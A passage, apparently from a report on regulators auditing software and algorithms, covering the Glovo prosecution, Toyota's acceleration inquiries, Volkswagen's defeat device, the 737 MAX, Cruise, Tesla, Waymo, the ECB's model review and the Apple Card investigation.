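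In December 2024, the day before Pierre was due to appear before the investigating judge, Glovo announced that it would employ its roughly 15,000 self-employed riders. Delivery Hero, its German parent, expected this to cost about €100 million. Glovo disconnected the last self-employed riders on 1 July 2025 and offered contracts of 15 to 25 hours a week, according to WageIndicator's *Glovo disconnects its last self-employed riders in Spain*. Some former riders sued for unfair dismissal.

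In March 2025, five inspectors from Badajoz, Cantabria, Salamanca and Oviedo testified in the continuing criminal case that Glovo had failed to comply with court rulings, according to WageIndicator's *Labour Inspectors Accuse Glovo of Failing to Comply with Court Rulings* (2025). The defence replied that Glovo had changed its business model in order to comply.

In July 2026 the defence asked the judge to close the case, accusing the inspectorate of bias and "possible secondary motivations", according to Público's *El jefe de Glovo pide el archivo de la causa* (2026). The commercial judge had made a similar accusation a year earlier, so the inspectors' poor performance in the civil trial may also have weakened them as witnesses in the criminal case.

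The prosecutors nevertheless asked for Pierre to stand trial, Solé Altimira reported on 4 September in *La Fiscalía pide llevar a juicio al fundador de Glovo* (2026). Labour inspectorate officials are among the witnesses, according to Qué!'s *Piden enviar a juicio al fundador de Glovo, Oscar Pierre* (2026). On 22 September Libre Mercado reported that the judge had ended the investigation and given the parties ten days to make submissions before sending the case to trial.

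The criminal judge called it an "unquestionable reality" that the riders had kept working under the same conditions. In his view, Glovo still directed their daily work through a mandatory app, which determined how they made deliveries and at what price, and controlled the process through algorithmic management. The commercial judge had found that Glovo gave no instructions and had no direct control. He had focused on what each rider was allowed to do, while the criminal judge focused on who ran the system. Examining the assignment software could show whether refusals or higher prices affected later offers, but not how much weight each judge's view deserves.

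Regional high courts are also divided. In August 2026, LegalToday's *El TSJ de Murcia confirma las altas en la Seguridad Social* reported that Murcia's court had upheld the registration of 140 riders with Social Security as employees. In November, according to El Derecho's *El TSJ de Extremadura declara que no existe relación laboral*, the court in Extremadura, the region where one of the criminal case's inspector witnesses works, in Badajoz, held that Glovo had rebutted the Rider Law's presumption. That ruling may help Pierre, because it is harder to show that an executive knowingly broke the law when judges disagree about what it required.

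In August 2026 the labour ministry opened a public consultation on extending the Rider Law to all digital platforms, including those for domestic services, according to RTVE's *Trabajo lanza una consulta pública* (2026). Spain then missed the 2 December deadline to implement the Platform Work Directive, which would also let the inspectorate itself request information about platforms' algorithms.

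## Engineering examinations: cars and aircraft

Labour inspectors in Spain could not judge the value of what a platform told them about its algorithm. Regulators of cars and aircraft are better placed, because they employ engineers, run laboratories and examine software that controls a machine they can drive or take apart. American regulators have still missed serious software problems, sometimes because nobody on the staff understood the system or because they believed the manufacturer.

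### Toyota: an investigation without software engineers

In the 2002 model year, Toyota replaced the mechanical link between the Camry's accelerator pedal and its throttle with sensors that read the pedal's position and a computer that opens the throttle. The throttle is the valve that controls how much air reaches the engine, and so how much power it produces. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce (2010) wrote to the transportation secretary, Ray LaHood, that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, had received about 2,600 complaints of sudden acceleration in Toyotas between January 2000 and January 2010.

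NHTSA investigated the electronics once in that time, in 2004, after receiving 37 complaints. Twenty days later the lead investigator, Scott Yon, excluded longer incidents in which the brakes had allegedly failed to stop the car, which removed 27 of the complaints. NHTSA staff later explained that no single fault could open the throttle and disable the brakes, so a driver who reported both had probably pressed the wrong pedal. That may well be right for most such reports, but the investigators had discarded the complaints most likely to contradict it. One came from a driver whose Camry had crossed three lanes of an interstate highway and hit the median. The driver had looked down during the incident and seen their foot squarely on the brake.

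Before a technical meeting, Yon told Toyota by email that it could "supplement or disregard" some of his agenda, explaining, "I'm not very knowledgeable on this system." Toyota demonstrated its safety features on 24 June 2004, and NHTSA closed the case on 22 July. The committee found no sign that anyone at the agency had consulted an electronics expert or questioned Toyota's claims.

In February 2010 NHTSA officials told the committee's staff that the agency employed no electrical or software engineers. The Congressional Research Service's *Unintended Acceleration in Passenger Vehicles* counted two electrical engineers. WardsAuto's *DOT’s LaHood Grilled by Congress on NHTSA Abilities, Toyota* reports that LaHood told Congress some of NHTSA's 125 engineers had electrical expertise and that the agency would add 66 posts. Even the more generous count was very low for an agency that received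 30,000 complaints a year. The 2004 investigation failed because the agency lacked the necessary skills, and NHTSA did not use its power to hire outside experts.

### NASA reads the code

In the spring of 2010 NHTSA borrowed engineers from NASA. NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011) lists more than 30 specialists in software, electronics, human behaviour and other fields. They describe their access to Toyota's designs, engineers and source code as unrestricted. NHTSA supplied six cars it had bought from owners who had complained.

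The team concentrated on the 2005 four-cylinder Camry, whose parts resembled both earlier and later versions. They worked out how the system should respond to each possible failure, searched more than 280,000 lines of code with automated tools, and built models of the throttle software and checked them on test benches. They also exposed the six cars to electromagnetic interference well above the levels required for certification. The interference sometimes slowed or stalled the engine but never opened the throttle.

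They identified two ways in which the electronics could, in theory, open the throttle wide without leaving an error code:

- **Two electrical faults in the pedal sensors.** Both would need precise values and the right timing to imitate a driver's foot. The team found half of this in a pedal from one complainant's car, where a "tin whisker", a hair-like crystal of metal, had joined two sensor signals. It made the car jumpy, though releasing the pedal still closed the throttle.
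- **A software malfunction.** The main processor would have to open the throttle while the rest of the engine ran normally, and a second chip that monitors it would have to miss the error. The team found no path in the code that led there.

They tested the first possibility against repair records. If pairs of undetected faults were causing the complaints, single faults should have been far more common, and those leave an error code and send the owner to a garage. The warranty data showed no such pattern. As with Glovo's excellence score, records from the whole fleet made the pedal easier to understand.

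Testing alone could not have settled the matter, because the events were too rare. NASA put reports of unintended acceleration at about one per 1.4 billion miles driven. Toyota said it had tested its systems over 35 million miles, which at that rate gave it roughly a 1 in 40 chance of seeing even one event. If the true rate were ten times the reported one, the chance would be only about 1 in 5.

NASA concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause of the large throttle openings drivers described. It added that the absence of proof did not clear the system, because no reasonable amount of analysis could show that such complex software had no errors. The Department of Transportation announced the results in February 2011, along with plans to propose rules on brakes that override the accelerator and on event data recorders, which store a few seconds of data around a crash. LaHood went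 further than the engineers and said that there was no electronic cause, "period". Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a consultancy critical of NHTSA, said the agency had made it extremely hard for outsiders to check how it and NASA reached their conclusions.

### The litigation experts

Other engineers then got longer access. In 2007 a 2005 Camry crashed in Oklahoma, killing a passenger and injuring the driver, Jean Bookout. The plaintiffs in the resulting case relied on Michael Barr, a specialist in the software inside devices. His slides for the 2013 trial, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, describe how he and three colleagues from his firm spent about 18 months with Toyota's code in a secure room in Maryland, building on NASA's earlier review.

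He reported that NASA had worked from wrong or missing information on several points:

| | NASA's understanding, according to Barr | What Barr reported |
|---|---|---|
| Protection of the main chip's memory against random errors | Present | Absent |
| Back-up copies of critical values | Always kept | Missing for some, including the throttle command |
| Use of the stack, memory that corrupts other data if it overflows | 41% | 94% |
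| Code of the monitor chip | Not supplied to NASA | Reviewed, after the supplier's code became available |

NASA's report lists memory protection and back-up copies among the system's defences, which supports Barr's account of what the team believed. Toyota had no copy of the monitor chip's code because a supplier had written it.

Barr's theory is that a car could run away if a memory error stopped one of the 24 programs, called tasks, that the engine computer runs at once. This task, which the court called "Task X", reads the pedal and calculates how far to open the throttle. If it stops, a separate task keeps driving the throttle motor with the last command it received, and the pedal no longer has any effect. Most of the safety features are also in Task X, so they stop too. The computer's "watchdog", which should restart software that has hung, does not detect the failure. The monitor chip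 reacts only when the driver's use of the brake changes, and a driver who was already braking when the task stopped has to take their foot fully off the brake before the chip acts.

In a vehicle test after the task had stopped running, a car with its cruise control set to 68 miles an hour exceeded 90, and the throttle stayed stuck for about 30 seconds. But Barr conceded that he could not identify with complete certainty which defect had caused the Oklahoma crash, since restarting the car erases the evidence. The 24 tasks could also fail in more than 16 million combinations (2²⁴), too many to test. Koopman (2014), the plaintiffs' other software expert, cites physical evidence as well: 150 feet of skid marks, which implied that the throttle had been open while the driver braked. In October 2013 the jury found Toyota liable, and the company settled before the jury could set punitive damages.

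NHTSA was not persuaded. The Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2015) reported the agency as saying that its Ohio research centre, Toyota and the computer's maker had all been unable to reproduce the fault Barr described. When NHTSA denied another owner's petition in March 2016, it wrote that the software experts had found no precise cause and that simulating the conditions they proposed had not produced sudden acceleration. It quoted lawyers for Toyota owners in a separate group of lawsuits, who had told a court they could not reproduce the acceleration under driving conditions. It also said that its decision was not a finding that no defect existed.

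The jury and NHTSA had partly different questions to answer, since the jury in a civil trial had to decide what was more likely than not in one crash, whereas NHTSA was looking for a defect it could order Toyota to repair in a whole model range. Barr gave strong evidence that the software had weaknesses and that NASA had not known about all of them. His evidence that those weaknesses caused the complaints is weaker, because nobody has shown Task X dying in ordinary driving. NASA had unusual skill but incomplete access, and it took some of Toyota's answers on trust.

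A log of what the software was doing before each incident would have been more useful than either reading of the code, but NASA noted that the cars could not record one. Even the simpler event data recorders take skill to read. In the case NHTSA rejected in 2016, a Lexus had hit a building, and its recorder appeared to show the driver pressing the accelerator and the brake together. The petitioner saw this as a sign of corrupted data. NHTSA explained that the recorder's brake reading was current, while its accelerator reading could be half a second old. Data from another computer in the car showed that the driver had not pressed both pedals at once. NHTSA concluded that the driver had hit the accelerator by mistake and braked too late.

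In March 2014 the Justice Department announced that Toyota had admitted misleading consumers and the regulator about unintended acceleration and would pay $1.2 billion. The admissions concerned floor mats and sticking pedals rather than software, but they are a reason to be cautious about Toyota's other statements from those years.

### What the National Academies advised

NHTSA had also asked the US National Academies for advice. The National Research Council's *The Safety Promise and Challenge of Automotive Electronics* concluded in 2012 that NHTSA had been justified in closing the Toyota investigation. That conclusion relied partly on NASA's study and came before Barr testified. But the report found it troubling that NHTSA had been unable to answer questions about a technology that was by then fairly simple and mature.

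The committee thought it unrealistic for NHTSA to employ experts in every relevant field. It recommended a standing panel of outside specialists in software, electronics and human factors that NHTSA could consult on any investigation, and a review of the skills its defect investigators would need. It did not say how many engineers NHTSA should hire, because NHTSA had not yet decided what they would do. The committee also supported data recorders in all new cars and suggested studying recorders that log much more data, since a software fault may leave no physical trace.

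### Volkswagen: a test the car could recognise

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) had good laboratories and knew diesel engines well, so their failure to catch Volkswagen had little to do with engineering skill. But carmakers knew exactly how the agencies would test. A car ran on rollers through a published sequence of speeds, with its steering wheel still. After a model went on sale, the EPA relied mainly on tests that manufacturers ran on customers' cars, and tested only a few dozen vehicles a year itself, according to the Congressional Research Service. Neither kind of test showed a problem with Volkswagen's diesels.

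The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, commissioned West Virginia University to measure what diesel cars emitted in real driving. The researchers chose a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5, according to Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. They fitted portable instruments to the cars and drove them on ordinary roads. In 2014 they reported that the Jetta emitted roughly 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and the Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had passed in the laboratory. The BMW mostly stayed within the limit, so the excess emissions were not common to all diesel cars.

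This was in effect a black-box test, and like most such tests it revealed a problem but not its cause. Volkswagen offered technical explanations and, in December 2014, began a recall to update the software.

CARB then tested repaired cars and found their emissions on the road still too high. It also altered the laboratory test, repeating one phase instead of running the standard sequence once, and emissions rose as the test went on. The car's own diagnostic system, which would normally have detected a faulty part, reported no fault. The agencies demanded an explanation, and the EPA would not certify the 2016 models without one. California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* recounts that Volkswagen admitted what it had done in September 2015.

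Volkswagen's software recognised the official test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the running time of the engine and the air pressure. It turned the emission controls fully on only during the test, and on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Simulated audits have the same weakness whenever the audited company can recognise the auditor's queries. The agencies had trusted the test, but a relatively cheap outside study found the excess emissions that years of official testing had missed.

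The agencies found more defeat devices once they stopped announcing every detail of their tests. A week after the first violation notice, the EPA told manufacturers that it might add tests designed to expose such software. In November 2015 it accused Volkswagen of using a similar device in the larger, 3.0-litre engines of certain 2014 to 2016 model-year cars. The EPA's *All 3.0-Liter Diesel Engine Vehicles Affected* (2015) records that company officials then told the agency that the problem extended to all 3.0-litre diesels from 2009 to 2016.

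Regulators took longer to check Volkswagen's remedy than to find the offence. CARB rejected the company's recall plan for the smaller engines in January 2016, and the EPA agreed, according to the EPA's *California Air Resources Board rejects VW 2-liter diesel recall plan* (2016). An earlier software update from Volkswagen had not solved the problem, and this time CARB required proof before any car was changed.

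### The Boeing 737 MAX: reviewers who did not know what the software did

Carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA looks for defects afterwards. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), by contrast, approves aircraft designs before they enter service, and the National Academies committee found that it exercised "far greater oversight" of how manufacturers verify their designs.

However, the FAA does much of that work through the manufacturers' own employees. Under Organization Designation Authorization, Boeing staff examined designs and approved documents on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid their salaries. About 1,500 people did this work, and an FAA office of a few dozen oversaw them. Delegation gives the regulator access to people who know the aircraft and whom it could hardly afford to hire. It also means FAA engineers look closely mostly at what the company presents as new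 or risky.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and in some manoeuvres they pushed the nose up. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the aircraft handle like its predecessors. It worked in these steps:

1. A vane on the side of the nose measured the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.
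2. If the angle was too high and the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Each activation lasted up to about ten seconds.
3. If the pilots corrected the movement with the trim switches on their control columns, MCAS stopped. Five seconds later, if the vane still showed a high angle, it started again.

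The aircraft had two vanes, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. The first version of MCAS also required a high acceleration reading and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Boeing then extended it to low speeds, dropped the acceleration condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. After these changes, a single faulty vane could cause MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly, and two uncorrected activations could move the stabiliser nearly to the end of its travel.

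On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea after a wrongly calibrated vane had set off MCAS more than 20 times. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines aircraft crashed after another vane failed. The two crashes killed 346 people.

The transport department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents describing the more powerful version of MCAS. FAA test pilots knew of the change, but key certification engineers and the staff who decided how much training pilots needed said they did not. So part of the failure was poor communication within the FAA. An international panel of aviation regulators had found in 2019 that Boeing's documents never presented MCAS as a complete function that a reviewer could assess.

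The House transportation committee's investigation, which ended in September 2020, found that some of this was deliberate. According to notes from a 2013 meeting, Boeing planned to describe MCAS outside the company as part of an existing system, because a new function would mean more certification work and more training. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training. A Boeing test pilot who faced an unexpected MCAS activation in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond and called the result catastrophic. Boeing did not report this result to the FAA, and kept assuming in its safety analysis that pilots would react in about four seconds.

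The FAA agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that set training requirements. The settlement was worth more than $2.5 billion, mostly compensation to airlines. A jury later acquitted one of the pilots, the only person prosecuted.

The 737 MAX is therefore mainly a case of misplaced trust. The FAA had engineers who could have understood a single-sensor design and legal access to every document, but it did not know that it needed to ask. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that up to 15 more fatal accidents could occur over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. The agency still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on a fix, and relied on reminding pilots of an existing emergency procedure. The estimate assumed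 that nearly all crews would carry out that procedure correctly.

By the time the FAA cleared the Boeing 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020, Boeing had changed MCAS to compare both angle-of-attack vanes, switch itself off if they disagreed, and act only once each time the angle rose too high. Pilots also had to train in a simulator. This time the FAA's own staff reviewed MCAS instead of delegating it.

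Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including any system that moves the flight controls without the pilot's direct input. The FAA must now approve each company employee who acts on its behalf and assign them FAA advisers. It may not delegate findings about critical design features until it has checked the assumptions behind them, including assumptions about how quickly pilots react. Managers who interfere with employees acting for the FAA face penalties, as do people who hide information.

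The law deals fairly well with a company that hides a function, since concealment is now an offence in itself. It is less effective when everyone misunderstands the function. The FAA also still delegates certification work, because it could not certify a modern airliner otherwise. In February 2024 an expert panel created by the Act reported that Boeing's reorganisation of its delegated staff had reduced, but not eliminated, managers' opportunities to retaliate against them.

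### Cruise: a report with the important part missing

Driverless taxis need no federal approval before they go on the road, so NHTSA regulates them after the fact and depends heavily on learning about crashes. In June 2021 it issued a Standing General Order that requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance, with penalties if they do not. At first, companies had to report the most serious crashes within a day.

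On the night of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) beneath it.

Cruise met officials the next day and played them video of the crash, but its staff did not mention the dragging. A law firm that Cruise later hired to investigate found that connection problems had interfered with some of the showings, and that more than 100 Cruise employees already knew what had happened when the meetings took place. The company's first written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

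California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for driverless cars, said it had learned of the second movement only from another government agency. Cruise insisted it had shown the department the full video. On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's permits. In November Cruise recalled all 950 of its vehicles to change how the software responds to a collision.

In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for the incomplete reports and to report more about its operations for at least two years. In November it admitted to the Justice Department that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation, and paid a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following month.

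No one needed Cruise's source code to establish any of this. The officials lacked one fact, which anyone with the complete video and time to watch it could have seen. Their trust in a summary made the lack of access worse. Two agencies exposed the gap within weeks by comparing notes, which shows the value of that contact.

### Tesla: data orders and an incomplete count

NHTSA's longest examination of driver assistance began in August 2021, after 11 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot had hit vehicles or people at emergency scenes. Autopilot steers and controls the car's speed, but the driver must stay alert and take over when necessary. The agency ordered Tesla to hand over crash data and descriptions of the software, tested cars, and asked 12 other carmakers about their systems for comparison.

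In its Autopilot investigation, unlike the Toyota one, NHTSA had to consider whether software that worked exactly as Tesla intended could still be unsafe because it let drivers stop paying attention. It concluded that Autopilot's checks on the driver were too weak for what the system allowed, and found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse had apparently played a part. Tesla disagreed with the analysis, but in December 2023 it recalled more than two million cars and sent them a software update with more warnings.

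When NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it also described gaps in Tesla's knowledge of crashes. The company mostly learned of crashes in which an airbag or similar device had deployed, and only if the car still had a working connection. NHTSA reported that airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to the police. A count of Autopilot crashes limited to those cases is therefore not comparable with national figures for all reported crashes. If the proportion were the same for Teslas, the count would miss more than four in five crashes and make Autopilot look over five times safer than it was.

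NHTSA opened a new inquiry the same day to find out whether the recall had worked. Cars that had received the update were still crashing, and drivers had to opt in to part of it and could later opt out. Checking whether a remedy worked is the fourth task of an audit, and the Garante had left it largely to Glovo. NHTSA could begin this check because crash reports kept arriving under the Standing General Order.

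Those reports had faults too. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into why Tesla had reported some crashes several months late, though the order required reports within one or five days. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed. By then, four crashes in poor visibility had also led the agency to examine Full Self-Driving, a more capable Tesla system that still needs a supervising driver. In October 2025 NHTSA opened another investigation, covering about 2.9 million cars, into reports that the system had run red lights and driven against traffic.

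Since asking NASA for help, NHTSA had created a small office for automated vehicles, and its investigators understood driver assistance well enough to challenge Tesla's explanations. But government-wide cuts in early 2025 removed several people from that office, and Reuters reported in May that NHTSA as a whole was losing more than a quarter of its staff. The agency can order more data than ever, but still needs people to analyse what it receives.

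### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs the largest American robotaxi service. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024 after 22 reports of its cars hitting gates, chains and other objects or breaking traffic rules. It closed the case in July 2025, after Waymo had recalled and updated its software.

A second investigation, in October 2025, began with video of a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus in Atlanta while children were getting off. Every US state forbids this. Waymo updated its software and in December filed a recall covering about 3,000 cars. But cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, had recorded 19 such violations since the start of the school year, some after Waymo said it had made the fix. The school district asked the company to keep its cars away from schools at the start and end of the day.

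Waymo did not control the district's cameras, so they were a better test of the remedy than any statement from the company. NHTSA asked Waymo for details of the updates and the incidents that followed them. In January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot fine anyone, opened its own inquiry in Austin.

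## Statistical tests and model inspections: banks and lenders

Bank supervisors, like the FAA, decide whether a company may use its design. A large bank needs its supervisor's permission before it can use its own model to calculate how much capital it must hold. In the euro area, a team of supervisors then monitors the bank from year to year, and specialists inspect its models on site. With these powers and specialists, bank supervisors should be able to audit algorithms if any existing inspectorate can.

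### How a bank turns loan records into a capital requirement

Capital is mainly shareholders' money, which absorbs a bank's losses before depositors lose anything. Banks must hold more of it against riskier loans. International standards come from the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors. They let a bank use standard percentages or, with permission, estimate the risk itself. For each group of similar borrowers, the bank's model estimates three quantities:

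- the probability of default (PD), the chance that a borrower fails to repay within a year
- the loss given default (LGD), the share of the debt that the bank then loses
- the exposure, the amount the borrower would owe at that point.

The estimates come from the bank's records of past borrowers, but regulators set the formula that converts them into capital. For home loans it is:

capital = exposure × LGD × [N((G(PD) + √0.15 × G(0.999)) ÷ √0.85) − PD]

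N gives the probability of a value below a given point on a bell curve, and G does the reverse. The first term in the square brackets is the share of borrowers who would default in a year so bad that only one in a thousand is worse. The 0.15 measures how strongly borrowers tend to default together. The formula subtracts PD because banks should already have set money aside for ordinary losses.

In the very bad year, about 23% of borrowers with a PD of 3.1% would default. A €200,000 mortgage with that PD and an LGD of 20% therefore requires about €8,100 of capital. Supervisors usually multiply this by 12.5 and call the result risk-weighted assets, here about €101,000, because the basic minimum is 8% of that figure. If the bank puts the PD at 2.7% instead, the capital drops to about €7,500. Low estimates therefore save a bank money, even when they are honest mistakes.

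An auditor can check a credit model's predictions against later defaults, and a trading model's predictions against later losses. A bank's value-at-risk model, for example, estimates the daily loss that the bank should exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. In a year of 250 trading days, losses should exceed the estimate two or three times, and ten times would be strong evidence that the model is wrong.

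### The ECB's review of internal models

The European Central Bank (ECB) took over supervision of the euro area's largest banks in 2014. Supervisors had worried since the financial crisis that banks' models gave different results for similar risks. In 2016 the ECB and the national authorities started a review, which the ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) describes in detail.

Over more than a year of preparation, specialists wrote a guide to how the ECB understood the law, a standard data request and a common set of tests. From spring 2017 to the end of 2019, inspectors then carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks, which held more than 85% of the assets of all the banks that the ECB supervises directly. The inspectors could review nearly every trading-risk model, but there were too many credit models to do the same, so they chose the ones that covered the most lending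 or seemed to perform worst. The chosen models covered about two-thirds of the relevant lending.

Each team combined ECB staff, national supervisors and outside consultants. Specialists, usually including some from a different national authority, checked the draft reports so that similar flaws led to similar findings. The bank could comment before the report became final.

The inspectors made more than 5,800 findings, or about 29 per investigation, and rated about 30% of them as serious. In lending to households and small businesses, they found at least one serious problem with the LGD in 95% of the investigations that covered it, and with the PD in 67%. Some of the mistakes were simple arithmetic. The ECB gives this example of a bank whose lending is growing:

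| Year | Borrowers | Defaults | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 25 | 5.0% |
| 2 | 800 | 30 | 3.8% |
| 3 | 1,200 | 35 | 2.9% |
| 4 | 1,500 | 40 | 2.7% |
| 5 | 1,800 | 45 | 2.5% |
| 6 | 2,100 | 50 | 2.4% |
| 7 | 2,400 | 55 | 2.3% |

EU law requires the average of the yearly rates, which here is 3.1%. In several investigations, inspectors found that the bank had instead divided all its defaults by all its borrowers, which here gives 280 ÷ 10,300, or 2.7%. That method gives more weight to the later years, when the bank had more customers and a smaller share of them defaulted. For the mortgage above, it would cut the capital by about 7%. Some banks also counted customers who had no credit with them and so were less likely to default.

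The choice of years can matter much more. In another of the ECB's examples, the average default rate is 1.6% for 2005 to 2017 but only 0.8% for 2013 to 2017, a period that leaves out the financial crisis. The law requires at least five years of data, so a bank could meet that minimum and miss every bad year. Under the home-loan formula, using the lower rate would cut its required capital by more than a third. To find such errors, an inspector needs the yearly counts and a precise rule, but not the source code.

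### What happened after the inspections

The ECB could respond to a finding in three ways:

| Measure | Effect | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Advises the bank, without legal force | No deadline |
| Obligation | Requires the bank to correct, explain or document something | A fixed deadline, most often 12 to 18 months |
| Limitation | Restricts the model or raises the capital it produces | Usually until the ECB confirms in writing that the bank has fixed the problem |

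Foodinho lost little by delaying the changes the Garante ordered. Limitations address that weakness by making a bank hold extra capital until it proves that its repair worked. For trading models, the law multiplies value-at-risk by at least 3, and the ECB increased that multiplier according to the number and severity of unrepaired findings. The increase averaged 0.63 for the 30 banks concerned.

By April 2021 the ECB had issued or was preparing 253 decisions, and 74% of them contained at least one limitation. It estimated that the limitations, together with model changes it approved during the review, would raise the risk-weighted assets covered by the models it had inspected by 12%, or about €275 billion. At the basic 8% capital requirement, that increase requires €22 billion of capital. Banks' main capital ratio, their best-quality capital divided by their risk-weighted assets, fell by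 0.71 percentage points on average. For example, a bank with €10 billion of capital and €70 billion of risk-weighted assets has a ratio of 14.3%. If its risk-weighted assets rise by 5%, the ratio falls to 13.6%, although the bank has lost no money.

In a press release, the ECB (2021) attributed the increase to banks underestimating their risk. That is only part of the explanation, because the ECB also imposed limitations where an estimate was very uncertain or the bank managed its risks poorly. The 12% figure, however, leaves out banks that improved or abandoned their models before the inspectors arrived.

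The findings also reflect badly on earlier supervision. Supervisors had already permitted banks to use these models, so they had approved many of the flaws or failed to notice them. The ECB attributes some findings to national authorities interpreting the same rules differently. Other flaws probably appeared later, as the banks' customers changed.

The ECB reports that banks' estimates of loss given default for large companies varied much less after the review, and concludes that the review restored the models' credibility. But the ECB had set minimum values for many banks, often 45% for unsecured loans, and estimates that share a minimum will vary less. The narrower range therefore does not show that the models became better at predicting losses.

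Even the ECB was short of model inspectors before the review began, and filled the gap with consultants and staff from other kinds of inspection. Consultancies may also work for the banks, so their contracts required separate teams and a cooling-off period. The ECB also expected more work after the review, because banks would need it to inspect their repaired models. In 2019 it therefore adopted a plan to put more resources into inspections, set stricter priorities and make some inspections lighter.

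### Model risk management in the United States

American supervisors left more of the testing to the banks. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank loses money or makes bad decisions because a model is wrong or misused. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017. Banks were to keep a list of their models, including purchased ones, and document each well enough for an outsider to understand it. People who had not built the model were then to test it by checking the theory behind it, monitoring it in use and comparing its predictions with results. They needed enough authority to get a model changed.

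An examiner at such a bank can start from the list, read the testers' criticisms and ask what the bank did about them. This would have helped the Garante, whose inspectors discovered a rating in Foodinho's systems that its managers did not know about. But the testers work for the bank, just as the Boeing staff who approved documents for the FAA worked for Boeing. The ECB expects similar testing in Europe, and found that some banks' testers were not independent enough.

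On 17 April 2026 the three American agencies replaced this framework. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the documents they withdrew included the 2011 guidance, a 2021 statement on models used to detect money laundering, and the OCC's 1997 instructions for examining credit-scoring models. The new guidance lets banks match their testing to the risk. According to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), it is mostly relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

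The new text sets no enforceable standards, according to FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*. The 2011 text was also guidance, which examiners backed with their general power to demand sound management, so the change is smaller than it sounds. But examiners can no longer compare a bank's practice with the old, detailed text.

The new guidance also leaves out generative and agentic AI, although it still covers other AI models, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. It therefore gives no instructions to a bank that uses a language model to summarise loan applications, even though a faulty summary could affect a lending decision as much as a faulty credit score.

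### The Apple Card: a statistical audit of a lender

In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that the new Apple Card had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. One of Apple's co-founders described a similar gap. Goldman Sachs, which made the lending decisions, soon raised both women's limits. The bank held a New York charter, so the state's financial regulator, which now also helps oversee frontier AI developers, opened an investigation.

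The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) describes how the department investigated possible sex discrimination in lending. The department read several thousand pages of records, interviewed applicants who had complained, and obtained the bank's data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants, from the card's launch in August 2019 to the first complaints. That sample is large enough to detect a gap in approval rates of well under one percentage point. A unit that regularly tests lenders for discrimination then used regression, a standard statistical method, to estimate how much difference sex made among applicants with similar finances.

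Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and the department found no unlawful discrimination, intentional or not. It also asked Goldman Sachs to explain its decision on each person who had complained. The bank could always point to lawful factors, such as income, debts or missed payments. Spouses who shared their money often had different credit histories, for example because only one was on the mortgage.

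This kind of regression leaves out any gap that comes from the factors it holds equal. Suppose a lender offers $10,000 to people with high credit scores and $4,000 to everyone else, and 60% of men but only 50% of women have high scores. The average man gets $7,600 and the average woman $7,000. The regression would put the effect of sex at zero, because men and women with the same score get the same limit. The department acknowledged that credit scores can carry past discrimination into present decisions, even when a lender follows the law. Its report describes no search for a model that could predict defaults equally well with a smaller gap. Such a search is also relevant to whether a neutral-looking practice is lawful.

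The department did not publish its regression either, so outsiders cannot see which factors it held equal, how large any remaining difference was, or how it identified women. American law generally bars lenders from asking about sex on a credit card application, so auditors often guess it from first names. Wrong guesses shrink the measured gap. If the guesses are 94% accurate and the groups are equal in size, a true gap of 5 percentage points shows up as about 4.4.

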